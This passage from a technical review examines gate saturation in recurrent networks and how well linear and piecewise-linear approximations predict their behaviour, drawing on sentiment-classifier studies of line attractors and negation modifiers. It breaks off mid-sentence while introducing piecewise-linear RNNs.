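Some cells in these networks had recognisable functions. One started high at the beginning of each line and decayed with every character until the next newline. Another stayed on inside quotations, including one about 230 characters long. A linear approximation computed inside such a quotation could be accurate for two hundred characters and then fail at the closing quotation mark.

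*Distributed Deep Learning Models for Wireless Signal Classification with Low-Cost Spectrum Sensors* (2017) repeats the count on a two-layer LSTM that identifies how a radio signal was modulated. The first-layer gate values again stayed away from both 0 and 1. This is weak confirmation because the count covers only one input of 128 samples.

### Why another LSTM looked so different

In *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training*, Li, He and colleagues (2018) reported a seemingly opposite result. They trained an LSTM to translate German into English, fed it 10,000 sentence pairs from the training set and plotted its forget and input gate values. The values were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. If the spread were perfectly even, only 20% would count as saturated.

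The most likely reason is that the histograms cover only the first layer of the decoder, the half of the network that produces the translation. Karpathy and colleagues found diffuse gates in first layers. *GatedFWA* (2025) describes the same pattern in a much newer kind of language model, which combines windowed attention with a gated memory. The model's memory gates had a broad range of values in the lower layers and were sharply concentrated near 1 in the deeper ones.

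How often gates saturate also depends on the task. In *Multi-Timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020) trained the same three-layer LSTM on the Penn Treebank, about a million words of English text, and on artificial text that reproduced only its word-pair frequencies. For each unit, they averaged the forget gate over the test data and converted the mean $\bar f$ into a time scale, $-1/\ln \bar f$. In the artificial text, each word depends only on the one before, and the time scales clustered around half a step, which corresponds to a mean gate of about 0.14. On real text, they ranged up to 150 steps, but more than 90% were under 10 steps, which corresponds to a mean gate below about 0.905. Karpathy's networks predicted characters, which requires carrying information across more steps than predicting words does, and this may have pushed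 more of their gates towards 1.

The way a network is trained can change how its gates saturate, even when the task stays the same. *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks* (2019) applies the 0.1 and 0.9 thresholds to GRU encoder-decoders. In the ordinary models, most update gates were usually below 0.1, so they rarely let in new information. In the models trained with an extra signal, some of the decoder's update gates were often above 0.9.

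Li and colleagues went further and trained a variant whose gates sit near 0 or 1. During training they replaced each input and forget gate $\sigma(a)$ with

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{a + \ln U - \ln(1-U)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $U$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.9. The added noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so a gate with a pre-activation near 0 takes an almost random value. Only a large pre-activation gives a reliable gate, and training therefore favours large ones. They left the output gates alone because making those near-binary as well hurt performance.

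In the trained variant, the input gates were mostly near 1 and the forget gates were near either 0 or 1. Its translations were slightly better, scoring 31.95 on BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) against 31.00 for the ordinary LSTM. When Li and colleagues coarsely rounded and clipped the weights of the gates, the ordinary network fell to 21.97 and the variant only to 31.44, as we would expect if the variant's gates were saturated. These gates still switch, though. In a set of sample sentences, the forget gates were low mostly at function words, punctuation and clause boundaries. So the variant is close to a system with a few distinct regimes, and a linear approximation made in the middle of a clause would often fail at the end of it.

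Li and colleagues pooled all gates and steps into one histogram, while Karpathy and colleagues kept the gates separate. A pooled histogram can be even because each gate varies across the whole range, or because each gate stays near a different constant value. A single linear approximation would fail in the first case but work well in the second.

### Gates in recent language models

Most of the 2025 and 2026 measurements come from newer recurrent layers rather than LSTMs and GRUs. These layers store a matrix and multiply it by a forget or decay gate at each token. The largest networks measured are two of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 language models, with 27 billion and 2.4 trillion parameters. Each of their recurrent layers has several heads, which are separate memories running in parallel, each with one decay gate. *FlashQLA* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran both models on sequences of 32,000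 tokens and measured each head's decay window, which is the number of tokens, counting back from a given token, needed for the product of the head's gate values to fall below $e^{-10}$, or about 0.005%. The window was under 8,000 tokens for 67% of heads in the smaller model and 81% in the larger one.

These gates are far more saturated than the old threshold of 0.9 requires. A window of 8,000 tokens needs a geometric mean gate of about 0.9988, while a gate held at 0.9 would give a window of only 95 tokens. The old threshold would put a head that forgets within 1,000 tokens in the same class as one that remembers for 30,000.

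Lin and colleagues also compared each head's window across 24 inputs. Each head had a characteristic window, but its exact length depended on the input, so their software recomputes the length at run time. For this comparison, they used each head's median gate value and assumed a constant rate of decay. Occasional resets barely change a median, so the comparison could miss them, even though they matter most to a linear approximation.

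Such resets seem to happen in at least one recent design. *Sparse Delta Memory* (2026) tracks a model of about 1.4 billion parameters in which the forget gate averages about 0.95 but has a minimum near zero, because the model clears some memory slots completely when it overwrites them. The input gate averages about 0.50 and covers nearly its whole range. A linearisation at the average forget gate value would predict that about 60% of a change survives ten steps, even if the model clears the slot during those steps. An average and a minimum are not enough to determine how often the model clears a slot.

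### Time spent saturated and rate of switching

The fraction of time a gate spends saturated is a poor measure of how often a single linearisation will fail. A forget gate that is always open stays in one regime, which a single Jacobian describes well. Two forget gates that are each open for 900 of 1,000 tokens occupy the same point on Karpathy's plot, even if one closes once, for 100 tokens in a row, and the other closes for one token in every ten. But the first gate switches twice and the second about 200 times, and no change to the second gate's cell survives more than nine steps.

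A more useful statistic would be crossings per token, the number of times a gate moves into or out of a saturated range divided by the number of tokens. None of the studies above reports it, and it does not appear to be a standard measurement. The saturation fraction does set an upper limit on it. A gate that is open for 99.9% of tokens can enter or leave the open range at most twice per 1,000 tokens, so the nearly always open forget gates that Karpathy and colleagues found must switch rarely. A gate that is open half the time could cross at every token, so its saturation fraction does not limit how often it switches.

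Fan and colleagues come closest to measuring switching. In their comparison task, they tracked average gate values separately for the two informative tokens, which determined the answer, and for the filler tokens. In a GRU that learned the task on sequences of 100 tokens, the update gates moved towards overwriting at the informative tokens and towards keeping at the filler. In a run that failed, gate values did not clearly differ between the two. An LSTM that learned the task also had higher forget gates on filler. So at least some trained networks learn to switch at informative tokens. But these are single runs on a toy task, and averages over all hidden units don't show how many individual gates crossed a threshold.

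Crossings would not capture everything either. For the direct path through an LSTM cell, the true surviving fraction after $k$ steps differs from the prediction $(f^*)^k$ by the factor

$$\frac{\prod_t f_t}{(f^*)^k} = \exp\Big(\sum_t (\ln f_t - \ln f^*)\Big),$$

where $f^*$ is the gate at the operating point. A gate that drifts from 0.999 to 0.91 never leaves the saturated range, but after 100 steps at the first value 90% of a change remains, and after 100 steps at the second about 0.008%. For long forecasts, it would help to report how much $\ln f$ varies as well.

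Both statistics describe undisturbed runs and are of little use for interventions that themselves move a gate. For those, the useful quantity is the distance from the gate's pre-activation to the middle of the sigmoid, which is 2.2 for a gate at 0.9 and 6.9 for a gate at 0.999. The second gate is much harder to switch, but the usual count does not distinguish the two.

### How designers change saturation

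Giving forget gates a positive initial bias is an old remedy for the slow learning of gates near 1. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) traces the practice back to 2000. A bias of 1, which became a common choice, starts the gate at about 0.73 when its other inputs are zero.

Saturation in a trained network may therefore be partly left over from its initialisation. *ReGLA* (2025) tests this by starting the gates of a linear-attention model at extreme values. The ordinary gates had difficulty leaving the extremes during training, while gates with an added refining mechanism spread out over a wide range. *On the Importance of Gating* (2026) derives a similar effect for a simplified model of Mamba. The update to a decay factor $\alpha$ contains $(\alpha \ln \alpha)^2$, which peaks at 0.135 when $\alpha$ is about 0.37 and is only about 0.0001 at 0.99. In one experiment by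 Ohno and colleagues, LSTMs started with time scales spread between 1 and 5,000 steps, and these did not change during training.

Their own remedy, the fast gate $\sigma(\sinh a)$ from the previous section, helps because training has to reach a particular gate value, and the input needed to get there is unimportant. At any given gate value $f$, the fast gate is steeper than the sigmoid. Its slope is

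$$f(1-f)\sqrt{1+L^2}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{f}{1-f},$$

compared with $f(1-f)$ for the sigmoid. At $f = 0.99$ this is 0.047 instead of 0.0099. In a simplified problem where the gate has to reach 1, Ohno and colleagues proved that gates which saturate faster also approach their target faster.

The benefits were largest on tasks with very long dependencies. On a task that required adding two numbers from a sequence of 5,000 steps, networks with the fast gate learned sooner than those with the sigmoid. The gains on ordinary tasks were small. Accuracy rose from 95.7% to 96.2% on handwritten digits presented one pixel at a time in scrambled order, and perplexity on the Penn Treebank (lower is better) fell from 60.22 to 60.09.

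The fast gate helps linear analysis in one way and hurts it in another. At a gate value of 0.99, its slope is nearly five times that of a sigmoid, so the Jacobian captures more of how the gate will respond. But its pre-activation has to shift by only 2.2 for the gate to fall from 0.99 to 0.5, compared with 4.6 for a sigmoid, so a smaller intervention can switch it if the weights feeding the gates are of similar size. Training may rescale those weights, so only a direct test would show whether networks with fast gates switch more often. Some newer designs make the saturation point adjustable. *M$^2$RNN* (2026), for example, sets it for the forget gate with one parameter per head.

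### Random networks with steep gates

Counts of saturated gates do not explain what saturation does to the dynamics of a whole network. Krishnamurthy and colleagues worked this out for large networks with random weights, in continuous time. The state of unit $i$ follows

$$\frac{dh_i}{dt} = \sigma_z(z_i)\,\big[-h_i + R_i\big] + I_i, \qquad \sigma_z(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_z z}},$$

where $R_i$ is the signal from the other units, $I_i$ is the external input and $\alpha_z$ is the steepness of the update gate. A second gate, which they call the output gate, multiplies what each unit sends to the others, much as the reset gate does in a GRU. Its steepness is $\alpha_r$, and the gain $g$ sets how strongly each unit responds to its own state. In continuous time, a change persists if its eigenvalue is 0 rather than 1, and it grows if the real part is positive.

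As $\alpha_z$ increases, the update gates act more like switches. A unit with a closed gate is unaffected by the rest of the network and adds up its external input, so it contributes an eigenvalue near zero. In the limit of infinitely steep gates, the number of eigenvalues at exactly zero equals the number of closed gates, which is about half the units when the gates have no bias. The unstable eigenvalues also shrink towards zero exponentially in $\alpha_z$ if the gain is not too high. With a constant output gate, networks with gains between 2 and about 6.2 would be chaotic with ordinary gates but become marginally stable with infinitely steep ones. The network can then integrate its inputs over a wide range of parameters, whereas earlier models usually needed finely tuned or specially structured weights. In a simulation with $\alpha_z = 30$ and $g = 3$, the effect of an input along a slow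 direction lasted long after the input stopped, while the effect of an input along other directions faded quickly.

The obvious operating point at which to look for these slow modes is the state $h = 0$ with zero input, which is a fixed point when there are no biases. Every update gate there is half open, however steep it is, and its slope drops out for the reason given in the previous section. With a constant output gate, the largest real part of the eigenvalues at that point is $\tfrac12(g/2 - 1)$. For $g = 3$ this is 0.25, so the linearisation predicts that small changes grow by a factor of $e$ every four time units. This is correct at the zero state but badly wrong for the states that the steep-gated network visits during the rest of the run, where it barely moves.

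A linearisation at one of the visited states would capture the slow modes, but only for the gates closed at that moment. In one simulation with infinitely steep update gates, Krishnamurthy and colleagues sent a positive input to the gates for 20 time units. The network became chaotic and lost what it had been storing. In a Jacobian computed before the pulse, the closed gates have zero slope, so it predicts that the pulse has no effect. Gates can also switch without a pulse. In the binary-gate model of *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025), units keep switching between frozen and active while the network retrieves a memory, and stop only once the network settles. A Jacobian at the final state would therefore treat the wrong units as frozen for much of the retrieval.

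The output gate can make a linearisation fail more abruptly. When the gate is steep enough and $g$ is a little below 2, the zero state is stable without input, so a linearisation there predicts that every small change dies out. But a constant input to the units can push the network into strong chaos, where small changes grow exponentially. At $g = 3$, constant input instead suppresses chaos. A linearisation at zero input can therefore predict decay when small changes grow, or growth when they decay, even though the input never changes once it is on.

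These results may not apply to trained networks. The theory describes very large networks and assumes that their states are statistically independent of their weights. Training undermines this assumption because it adjusts the weights in response to the states. Trained gates also have biases, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues found suppress the abrupt transition to chaos. They only conjecture that the transition occurs in GRUs.

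The evidence for the slow modes is stronger. Can and colleagues found them in random GRUs and LSTMs that update in discrete steps, and trained gated networks often behave like integrators. But training can also produce an integrator by adjusting the weights while the gates stay half open. Determining which mechanism a particular trained network uses would require examining its gates while it integrates.

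## Sentiment classifiers: where one linear approximation works and where it fails

The best-documented test of linear approximation in trained gated networks comes from sentiment classification, which means deciding whether a review is positive or negative. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four kinds of network on this task: LSTMs, GRUs, vanilla networks, which have no gates, and update-gate networks, which have a single gate that mixes the old state with new content. Their three datasets contained 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Each network reads a text word by word, and a linear readout turns the final hidden state into a score, $w^\top h + b$, whose sign determines the classification.

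### A line of fixed points

The main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Across 1,000 test reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in its hidden state, whereas an untrained LSTM's states varied along many more directions. Words like "amazing" and words like "horrible" moved the state in opposite directions, and neutral words barely moved it.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues then found about 500 approximate fixed points under zero input for each architecture. In the Yelp LSTM, these points lay along a nearly straight curve aligned with the readout weights. When they started the LSTM from a randomly chosen state it had visited and gave it no input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps, so the state is usually close to one of these points while the network reads.

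This is an approximate line attractor, and the state's position along it works as a running total of the evidence. Zero input is a reasonable operating point, even though the network always receives a word as input, because the average word vector is very close to zero and linearising at that average gave similar results.

### How eigenvectors predict a word's lasting effect

Suppose the network starts at one of the fixed points, $h^*$, and we use the linear system computed there for the whole review. With the eigenvectors $r_a$ and $\ell_a$ defined earlier, the score after $T$ words is

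$$
w^\top h_T + b \;\approx\; w^\top h^* + b + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_a (w^\top r_a)\,\lambda_a^{T-t}\,(\ell_a^\top J^{\text{inp}} x_t).
$$

As before, each mode $a$ takes in part of the word and decays at its own rate. The new factor, $w^\top r_a$, measures how strongly the mode affects the score.

In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words, the next two about 100, and the rest decayed faster. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the end the slowest mode retains about 84% of the first word's contribution, while the next two each retain about 17%.

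If we keep only the slowest mode and round its eigenvalue to 1, each word adds a fixed amount, $(w^\top r_1)(\ell_1^\top J^{\text{inp}} x)$, to the score, regardless of its position in the text. Maheswaranathan and colleagues checked this with 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words. At fixed points all along the line, the projection $\ell_1^\top J^{\text{inp}} x$ had opposite signs for positive and negative words and was near zero for neutral ones. The vector $r_1$ pointed along the line, so a positive word moves the state to a neighbouring fixed point, where it stays until another informative word arrives.

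A bag-of-words model, which adds up one weight per word and ignores word order, is a strong baseline for sentiment classification. On Yelp it reached 93.37% accuracy, against 95.05% for the LSTM and 95.84% for the GRU. On IMDB it reached 88.53% and beat all four networks. A linear approximation that reduces an LSTM to a list of word weights therefore accounts for most of the LSTM's accuracy on this task.

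Other tasks need more slow modes. In their reply to NeurIPS reviewers, Maheswaranathan and colleagues predicted that a network trained on five-star ratings would still use a line, but a curved one. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), an overlapping team, tested this in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* and found a plane instead. One direction in the plane roughly tracks how positive a word is and the other how intense it is, so "okay" counts as evidence for three stars. When the classes were $N$ unrelated topics, the fixed points filled a shape with $N-1$ dimensions, such as a triangle for three topics. The networks that Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues trained to sort spoken requests had separate stable points and saddles rather than a continuous line.

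### Errors after one step and after many

To test the linear system numerically, Maheswaranathan and colleagues took the LSTM's true state at each step, found the nearest of the 500 fixed points and used the linear system there to predict the next state. They measured the error relative to the length of the true next state:

$$
\frac{\lVert h_{t+1}^{\text{LSTM}} - h_{t+1}^{\text{lin}} \rVert}{\lVert h_{t+1}^{\text{LSTM}} \rVert}.
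$$

The linear approximation's error was around 10% under favourable conditions, since the test restarts from the network's true state at every step and can use any of hundreds of Jacobians. A reviewer of the paper by Maheswaranathan and colleagues pointed out that the error also varied along the line attractor.

Whether a 10% error is small depends on the purpose. The error is divided by the length of the whole state, which contains everything the network has accumulated so far. If a word changes the state by 5% of that length, a 10% error is twice as large as the change we want to predict. Predicting no change would give an error of only 5% on that word.

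When they ran the linear dynamics for many steps, errors accumulated and the trajectories diverged from the LSTM's. They concluded that, in practice, no single linearised version could replace the full network. Smith and colleagues reused this error measure to evaluate their co-trained switching model and found the same divergence with standard linearisation.

The slow mode probably makes this worse. Suppose the linear model makes an error of size $e$ along the line at every step, and the eigenvalue in that direction is 0.999. After 175 steps, errors with the same sign add up to about $161e$, and independent random errors to about $12e$. In a direction with a time constant of two steps, the total never exceeds about $2.5e$. So the same slow direction that retains evidence in the linear model also accumulates its errors. Errors with the same sign are plausible because a model that overestimates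 the effect of "delicious" will tend to do so every time the word appears.

### Why a linear model trained directly did better

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also used the linearised LSTM as a classifier. It did much worse than the full LSTM, though they give no figure. A linear model they trained directly on the reviews was only about 3% worse than the full LSTM. They infer that the linearised LSTM fails because of approximation errors, not because linear models lack the expressive power for the task. This seems right, since the trained model has the same expressive limits and still does well.

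One likely source of error is that real words shift a unit's input too far for the linearisation to stay accurate. If a tanh unit rests at 0, where its slope is 1, and a word shifts its input by 3, the linearisation predicts a change of 3, but the actual change is 0.995. A linear model that learns a separate coefficient for each word can learn 0.995. Training can also correct errors that would build up over a whole review, whereas the Jacobian depends only on the network's behaviour near one point.

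However, the directly trained model is a separate classifier, trained on the reviews and not on the LSTM's states. Its accuracy is evidence that the task is nearly linear, but it doesn't show that the model would predict the effect of editing the LSTM's hidden state.

Another option is to fit a linear model to the network's own states, as Naiman and Azencot (2021) did in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models* for a GRU with 256 units trained on IMDB. They took the hidden states from 64 reviews and used least squares to find the matrix that best maps each state to the next. The states it predicted gave the same classification as the GRU's own more than 99% of the time. The matrix had four eigenvalues with magnitude above 0.99, so they argue that the slow dynamics have more than one dimension. One of its other eigenvectors picked out phrases such as "not bad".

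The 99% is less impressive than it looks, partly because each prediction starts from the GRU's true state one step earlier, which already contains nearly all the evidence from the review. The average squared relative error was 0.095, or a typical error of about 31% of the state's length. The matrix also takes no words as input, so it can't predict the effect of replacing one word with another.

### Words that change how the network reads the next ones

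A running total of word weights can't handle "not bad". Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) found that gated networks did slightly better than bag of words on Yelp, and suspected that they had some unknown mechanism for negation. Two of them, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, identified the mechanism a year later in a GRU trained on Yelp (*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, 2020). Shuffling the words of each test review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4%, to near the bag-of-words level, so word order accounts for most of its advantage.

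They looked for words that change how the network responds to whatever follows. Starting from a point $h^*$ on the line, they fed the GRU one word, $x^{\text{mod}}$, which took it to the state $h^{\text{mod}} = F(h^*, x^{\text{mod}})$. They then compared the input Jacobians at the two states:

$$
\Delta J^{\text{inp}} = \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\right|_{(h^{\text{mod}},\,0)} - \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\right|_{(h^*,\,0)} .
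$$

If this difference is zero, the next word has the same immediate effect, to first order, as it would have had without $x^{\text{mod}}$. They computed the Frobenius norm of the difference (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) for the 10,000 most common words. Most values were small, with a long tail of large ones. They classed every word above 0.1 as a modifier. The threshold was arbitrary, but they report that the results are not very sensitive to it. The modifiers included negators like "not" and "never", intensifiers like "definitely", and some less obvious words such as "zero", "two" and "poisoning".

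Modifiers push the state off the line. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo followed "not" or "extremely" with blank padding, the state returned to the line over 5 to 10 steps. They then looked for the main directions among the states that modifiers produced, leaving out the direction of the line. Two components explained 96.2% of the variance, and negators and intensifiers lay in different parts of the plane these components define. The deflection decayed with a mean time constant of 2.6 words along one component and 4.3 along the other.

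The two components affected most words in a similar way, but "stars" was sensitive only to the faster component, and "zero" and "five" pushed the state only along that one. This makes sense, since "zero stars" and "five stars" are both common in reviews and the number matters only to the word right after it.

The plane lies outside the two directions in which the GRU's state varies most overall. An analyst who kept only those two directions because they capture so much of the variance would discard the mechanism for negation.

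To check that the GRU uses the plane, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the state's component in the modifier subspace (here with three dimensions instead of two) at every step. Accuracy fell by as much as it had when they shuffled the words. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace had a negligible effect.

They also found that the GRU gives extra weight to the beginnings and ends of reviews. The emphasis on beginnings comes from its learned starting state, which lies off the line and acts like an intensifier. Removing the component off the line reduced test accuracy by 0.17%, or 68 reviews. The emphasis on endings arises because a sentiment word initially moves the score by more than its lasting effect, and the excess takes around 50 words to fade. Two ordinary modes of the recurrent Jacobian, with time constants of about 20 and 7 words, produce most of this excess. A linearisation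 on the line therefore captures the emphasis on endings if we keep those modes, but it misses the emphasis on beginnings.

### "Not bad" as an intervention

Suppose we replace "the" with "not" just before "bad" and want to predict how the score changes. The linear system at zero input treats each word separately, so it predicts a change equal to the effect of "not" alone minus the effect of "the" alone. The prediction would be the same if the next word were "good".

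Maheswaranathan and Sussillo isolated this problem with an artificial language. The words "awful", "bad", "the", "good" and "awesome" were worth −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. "Extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the sign of the next four. They generated random 50-word reviews and trained GRUs to output the running total. The trained network scored "good" as +1, "not good" as −1 and "not bad" as +1. "Not" pushed its state off the line for four steps and "extremely" for one, the same number of words that each modified.

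A system with two variables is enough to show where the linearisation goes wrong. Let $s$ be the position along the line and $m$ the displacement away from it:

$$
s_t = s_{t-1} + v_t\,(1 + m_{t-1}), \qquad m_t = \rho\, m_{t-1} + u_t .
$$

The value of the current word is $v_t$, and $u_t$ is its push off the line: −2 for "not", +1 for "extremely" and 0 for everything else. The number $\rho$ sets how quickly the push fades. The recurrent Jacobian, with the variables in the order $(s, m)$, is

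$$
J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & v_t \\ 0 & \rho \end{pmatrix}.
$$

The entry $v_t$ is the only way $m$ can affect the score, and it is zero when the input is zero. The linearisation predicts that "not" pushes the state off the line and the state then returns to it, with no effect on anything else.

| Phrase | True change in score | Linearisation on the line at zero input |
|---|---|---|
| good | +1 | +1 |
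| not good | −1 | +1 |
| bad | −1 | −1 |
| not bad | +1 | −1 |
| extremely good | +2 | +1 |

Giving "not" a weight of its own can't fix this. The weight would have to be +2 before "bad" and −2 before "good".

An ablation in the artificial language supports this account. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo took the state just after a modifier and removed its projection onto one left eigenvector of the nearby fixed point's Jacobian (or onto a complex pair). Removing one very fast mode eliminated the effect of "extremely" on "bad". Removing one oscillating pair eliminated the effect of "not", even with filler words in between. The Jacobian on the line therefore contains the modes that carry the modifier and their decay rates, but at zero input it does not capture their effect on the next word.

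The linear approximation works much better when the input Jacobian is computed at the state just after the modifier. Its predictions for the next word then averaged about 92% of the size of the full network's response. An analyst who knows that "not" has just appeared can therefore still use a linear model for the next word, if it is computed at that state rather than on the line.

For the Yelp GRU, they wrote the input Jacobian after a modifier as the one on the line plus a few correction terms:

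$$
J^{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}}) \approx J^{\text{inp}}(h^*) + \sum_{p=1}^{P} \big((h^{\text{mod}} - h^*)^\top m^p\big)\, A^p .
$$

Each $m^p$ is a direction off the line and each $A^p$ is a fixed matrix. The further the state is along $m^p$, the more of $A^p$ the formula adds. The formula multiplies the result by the next word $x$, which gives products of state and input that a linear system lacks. One term captured 83% of the variation across modifiers, two captured 96% and three 98%.

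For a given next word, though, the formula is linear in the state, which suggests that step-by-step linearisation could get much of "not bad" right in some cases. If the undisturbed run contains "the bad", the Jacobian at the second word has $v_t = -1$. Multiplying that by a push of −2 gives +2, the true change in the two-variable system. But if the undisturbed run contains "the the" and we replace both words with "not bad", the Jacobian at the second word has $v_t = 0$, and the prediction for the phrase is again −1 instead of +1. Neither paper tests step-by-step linearisation on such replacements, and with a real GRU the method would also have to predict the push from "not" accurately.

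### A word-count model with context

If the mechanism is mainly a product of a modifier and a nearby word, a simple model with such products should perform almost as well as the GRU. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo built several such models by extending bag of words. Each of 400 modifiers adjusts the weights of the words after it, and the adjustment decays exponentially at a rate learned for that modifier.

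| Model | Accuracy on Yelp |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% |
| Modifiers rescale the ordinary word weights | 94.76% |
| Modifiers use their own learned word weights | 95.40% |
| The same, with extra weight at the start and end | 95.63% |
| GRU | 95.84% |

The best extended model recovers 2.06 of the 2.27 percentage points between bag of words and the GRU, which is why Maheswaranathan and Sussillo claim to recover over 90% of the gain. This is strong evidence that they found most of what the GRU does with context on Yelp, but weaker evidence about any particular review, because two models can classify a review the same way even if a given "not" affects their outputs differently.

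The figure doesn't apply to IMDB, where the GRU scored 89.63% and bag of words scored 89.47%, so there was almost no gain to recover. The best extended model reached 90.75%, better than the GRU but worse than the LSTM's 91.59%.

A linear model can reach these accuracies even if it gets "not bad" wrong, because a review contains many sentiment words and misreading one of them rarely changes the sign of the total. Someone who validates the model by its accuracy on whole reviews could therefore miss a large error in its predicted effect of editing a single phrase.

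### What gates contribute

Neither paper mentions gate saturation. The line of fixed points doesn't require gates, since Maheswaranathan and colleagues also found it in vanilla networks, although the vanilla network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation.

Gated and vanilla networks differ more in how they handle modifiers. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found similar modifier effects in the LSTM and the update-gate network. The vanilla network had no clear modifier subspace, responded to "awful" in much the same way with or without "not" in front, and lost no accuracy from shuffling. They suspect that vanilla networks could in theory implement the same mechanism but are too hard to train to do so. This is plausible because a vanilla network's input Jacobian also depends on its state, through the slope of the tanh.

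In a GRU, gates offer a direct way to change the input Jacobian. Differentiating the GRU update with respect to the input gives

$$
J_t^{\text{inp}} = \operatorname{diag}\big((\tilde h_t - h_{t-1}) \odot z_t \odot (1-z_t)\big)\,W_z + \operatorname{diag}\big(z_t \odot (1-\tilde h_t^2)\big)\big[W + U \operatorname{diag}(h_{t-1} \odot r_t \odot (1-r_t))\,W_r\big].
$$

The term with $W_z$ describes how a word changes the update gate. Like its counterpart in the recurrent Jacobian, it is zero at a fixed point, where the candidate equals the state, so a linearisation on the line omits this effect. After "not" pushes the state away from the fixed points, the candidate and the state generally differ, and the term is no longer zero.

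This must account for some of the measured $\Delta J^{\text{inp}}$, but the rest of the expression also changes, because "not" changes $z$, $r$ and $\tilde h$. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did not separate these contributions. One could separate them by recomputing $\Delta J^{\text{inp}}$ for each modifier with the update gate held at its value on the line, and checking how much of the effect on "bad" remains.

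## Piecewise-linear approximations of gated networks

In the sentiment GRU, a linear map computed just after "not" predicted the next word's effect fairly well, but the map computed on the line of fixed points did not. A piecewise-linear approximation uses many such maps and a rule for where each one applies.

We build a piecewise-linear approximation of a trained network by replacing each smooth activation function with straight pieces. The hard sigmoid, $\operatorname{clip}(0.2a + 0.5,\,0,\,1)$, is 0 for $a$ below −2.5, 1 for $a$ above 2.5, and a line of slope 0.2 in between. It never differs from the ordinary sigmoid by more than 0.076. We can replace tanh with $\operatorname{clip}(a,-1,1)$ in the same way.

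For a network without gates, $h_t = \tanh(Uh_{t-1} + Wx_t + b)$, replacing tanh with a piecewise-linear function is enough to make the whole update piecewise linear. Once we know which piece each unit is on, the next state is a matrix times the old state, plus a matrix times the input, plus a constant. Each combination of pieces defines a region of states and inputs with its own linear map (strictly an affine one, because of the constant).

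### Why straight pieces do not make a gate linear

A gate multiplies a state. If the gate itself depends on that state through a sloping line, the product is a quadratic. Take the cell that clears itself when its value gets too high, $c' = fc$ with gate input $a = 4 - 8c$, and give it a hard sigmoid. The gate is then $f = \operatorname{clip}(1.3 - 1.6c,\,0,\,1)$, and

$$
c' = \begin{cases} c & c \le 0.1875\\ 1.3c - 1.6c^2 & 0.1875 < c < 0.8125\\ 0 & c \ge 0.8125. \end{cases}
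$$

The two outer regions are linear. In the middle region the slope is $1.3 - 3.2c$, which falls from 0.7 to −1.3 as $c$ increases across it. Suppose the cell is at $c = 0.25$, where the slope is 0.5, and we add 0.35. A linear approximation there predicts that the next value will rise by 0.175, but it falls by 0.021, even though the cell stays in the middle region.

We could cut the middle region into smaller pieces and join the ends of each with a straight line. Four equal pieces bring the error below 0.01 in this cell. But in a full network, the gate usually depends on many other units, so the product varies in more than one direction and needs many more pieces.

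The map is linear in the state, without dividing the pieces further, if the gate is on a flat piece or depends only on the input. When the gate depends only on the input, $f$ is a known number at each step, whichever piece it is on. This doesn't help with replacing an input, because $f(x)\,c$ is still the product of a term that depends on the input and one that depends on the state.

When the piecewise-linear approximations of the sigmoids and tanhs in a standard LSTM are all on their sloping segments, the new cell state is quadratic in the input and previous states because it contains the products $f \odot c$ and $i \odot g$. Multiplying by the output gate makes the hidden state cubic. A GRU can also reach degree three, because the reset gate multiplies the previous state inside the candidate and the update gate multiplies the candidate.

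Even the flat pieces introduce error. With the smooth sigmoid, the gate at $c = 0$ is 0.982, so 16% of a small change survives 100 steps. With the hard sigmoid, the gate is exactly 1, so all of the change survives and every state below 0.1875 is a fixed point. A hard sigmoid can therefore be accurate to within a few percent at each step and still be useless for a long forecast, unless we set the height of the flat piece to match the gate values the network uses.

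### How many regions there are

An LSTM unit has five nonlinear functions: three gates, the tanh for the new content, and the tanh applied to the cell state. If each function is approximated with three linear pieces, $n$ units have up to $3^{5n}$ combinations of pieces, or 243 for one unit and about $7 \times 10^{23}$ for ten.

Most of these combinations can't occur. In a one-unit LSTM with a fixed input, the three gates and the new content all depend on a single number, the hidden state. Each has two breakpoints, so the eight breakpoints divide the hidden state's range into at most nine intervals, which allow at most nine of the 81 combinations of gates and new content. The tanh on the cell has three pieces, so at most 27 of the 243 formal combinations can occur.

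The same argument works in more dimensions. It is easiest for networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute $\max(0,a)$ and so have only two pieces, off and on. Each ReLU contributes one boundary, a flat surface that divides the state space in two. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) uses this to count regions when a large network's activity stays in a subspace of few dimensions. For $H$ ReLUs that read $M$ state variables, the limit is

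$$\sum_{k=0}^{M} \binom{H}{k},$$

as Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, note for one design. With 20 ReLUs and six state variables there are about a million on-off combinations, and at most 60,460 of them can occur.

In practice, even fewer regions matter. A run of 1,000 steps visits at most 1,000 regions, and predicting an intervention requires only those that the undisturbed and disturbed runs pass through. As before, the difficulty is that the disturbed run may enter a region that is absent from all recordings of normal behaviour.

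### Networks built to be piecewise linear

Another way to avoid the polynomials is to use a network that has no multiplicative gates. Daniel Durstewitz introduced the piecewise-linear recurrent neural network, or PLRNN, in 2017 as a model of neural populations. Its state $z$ follows

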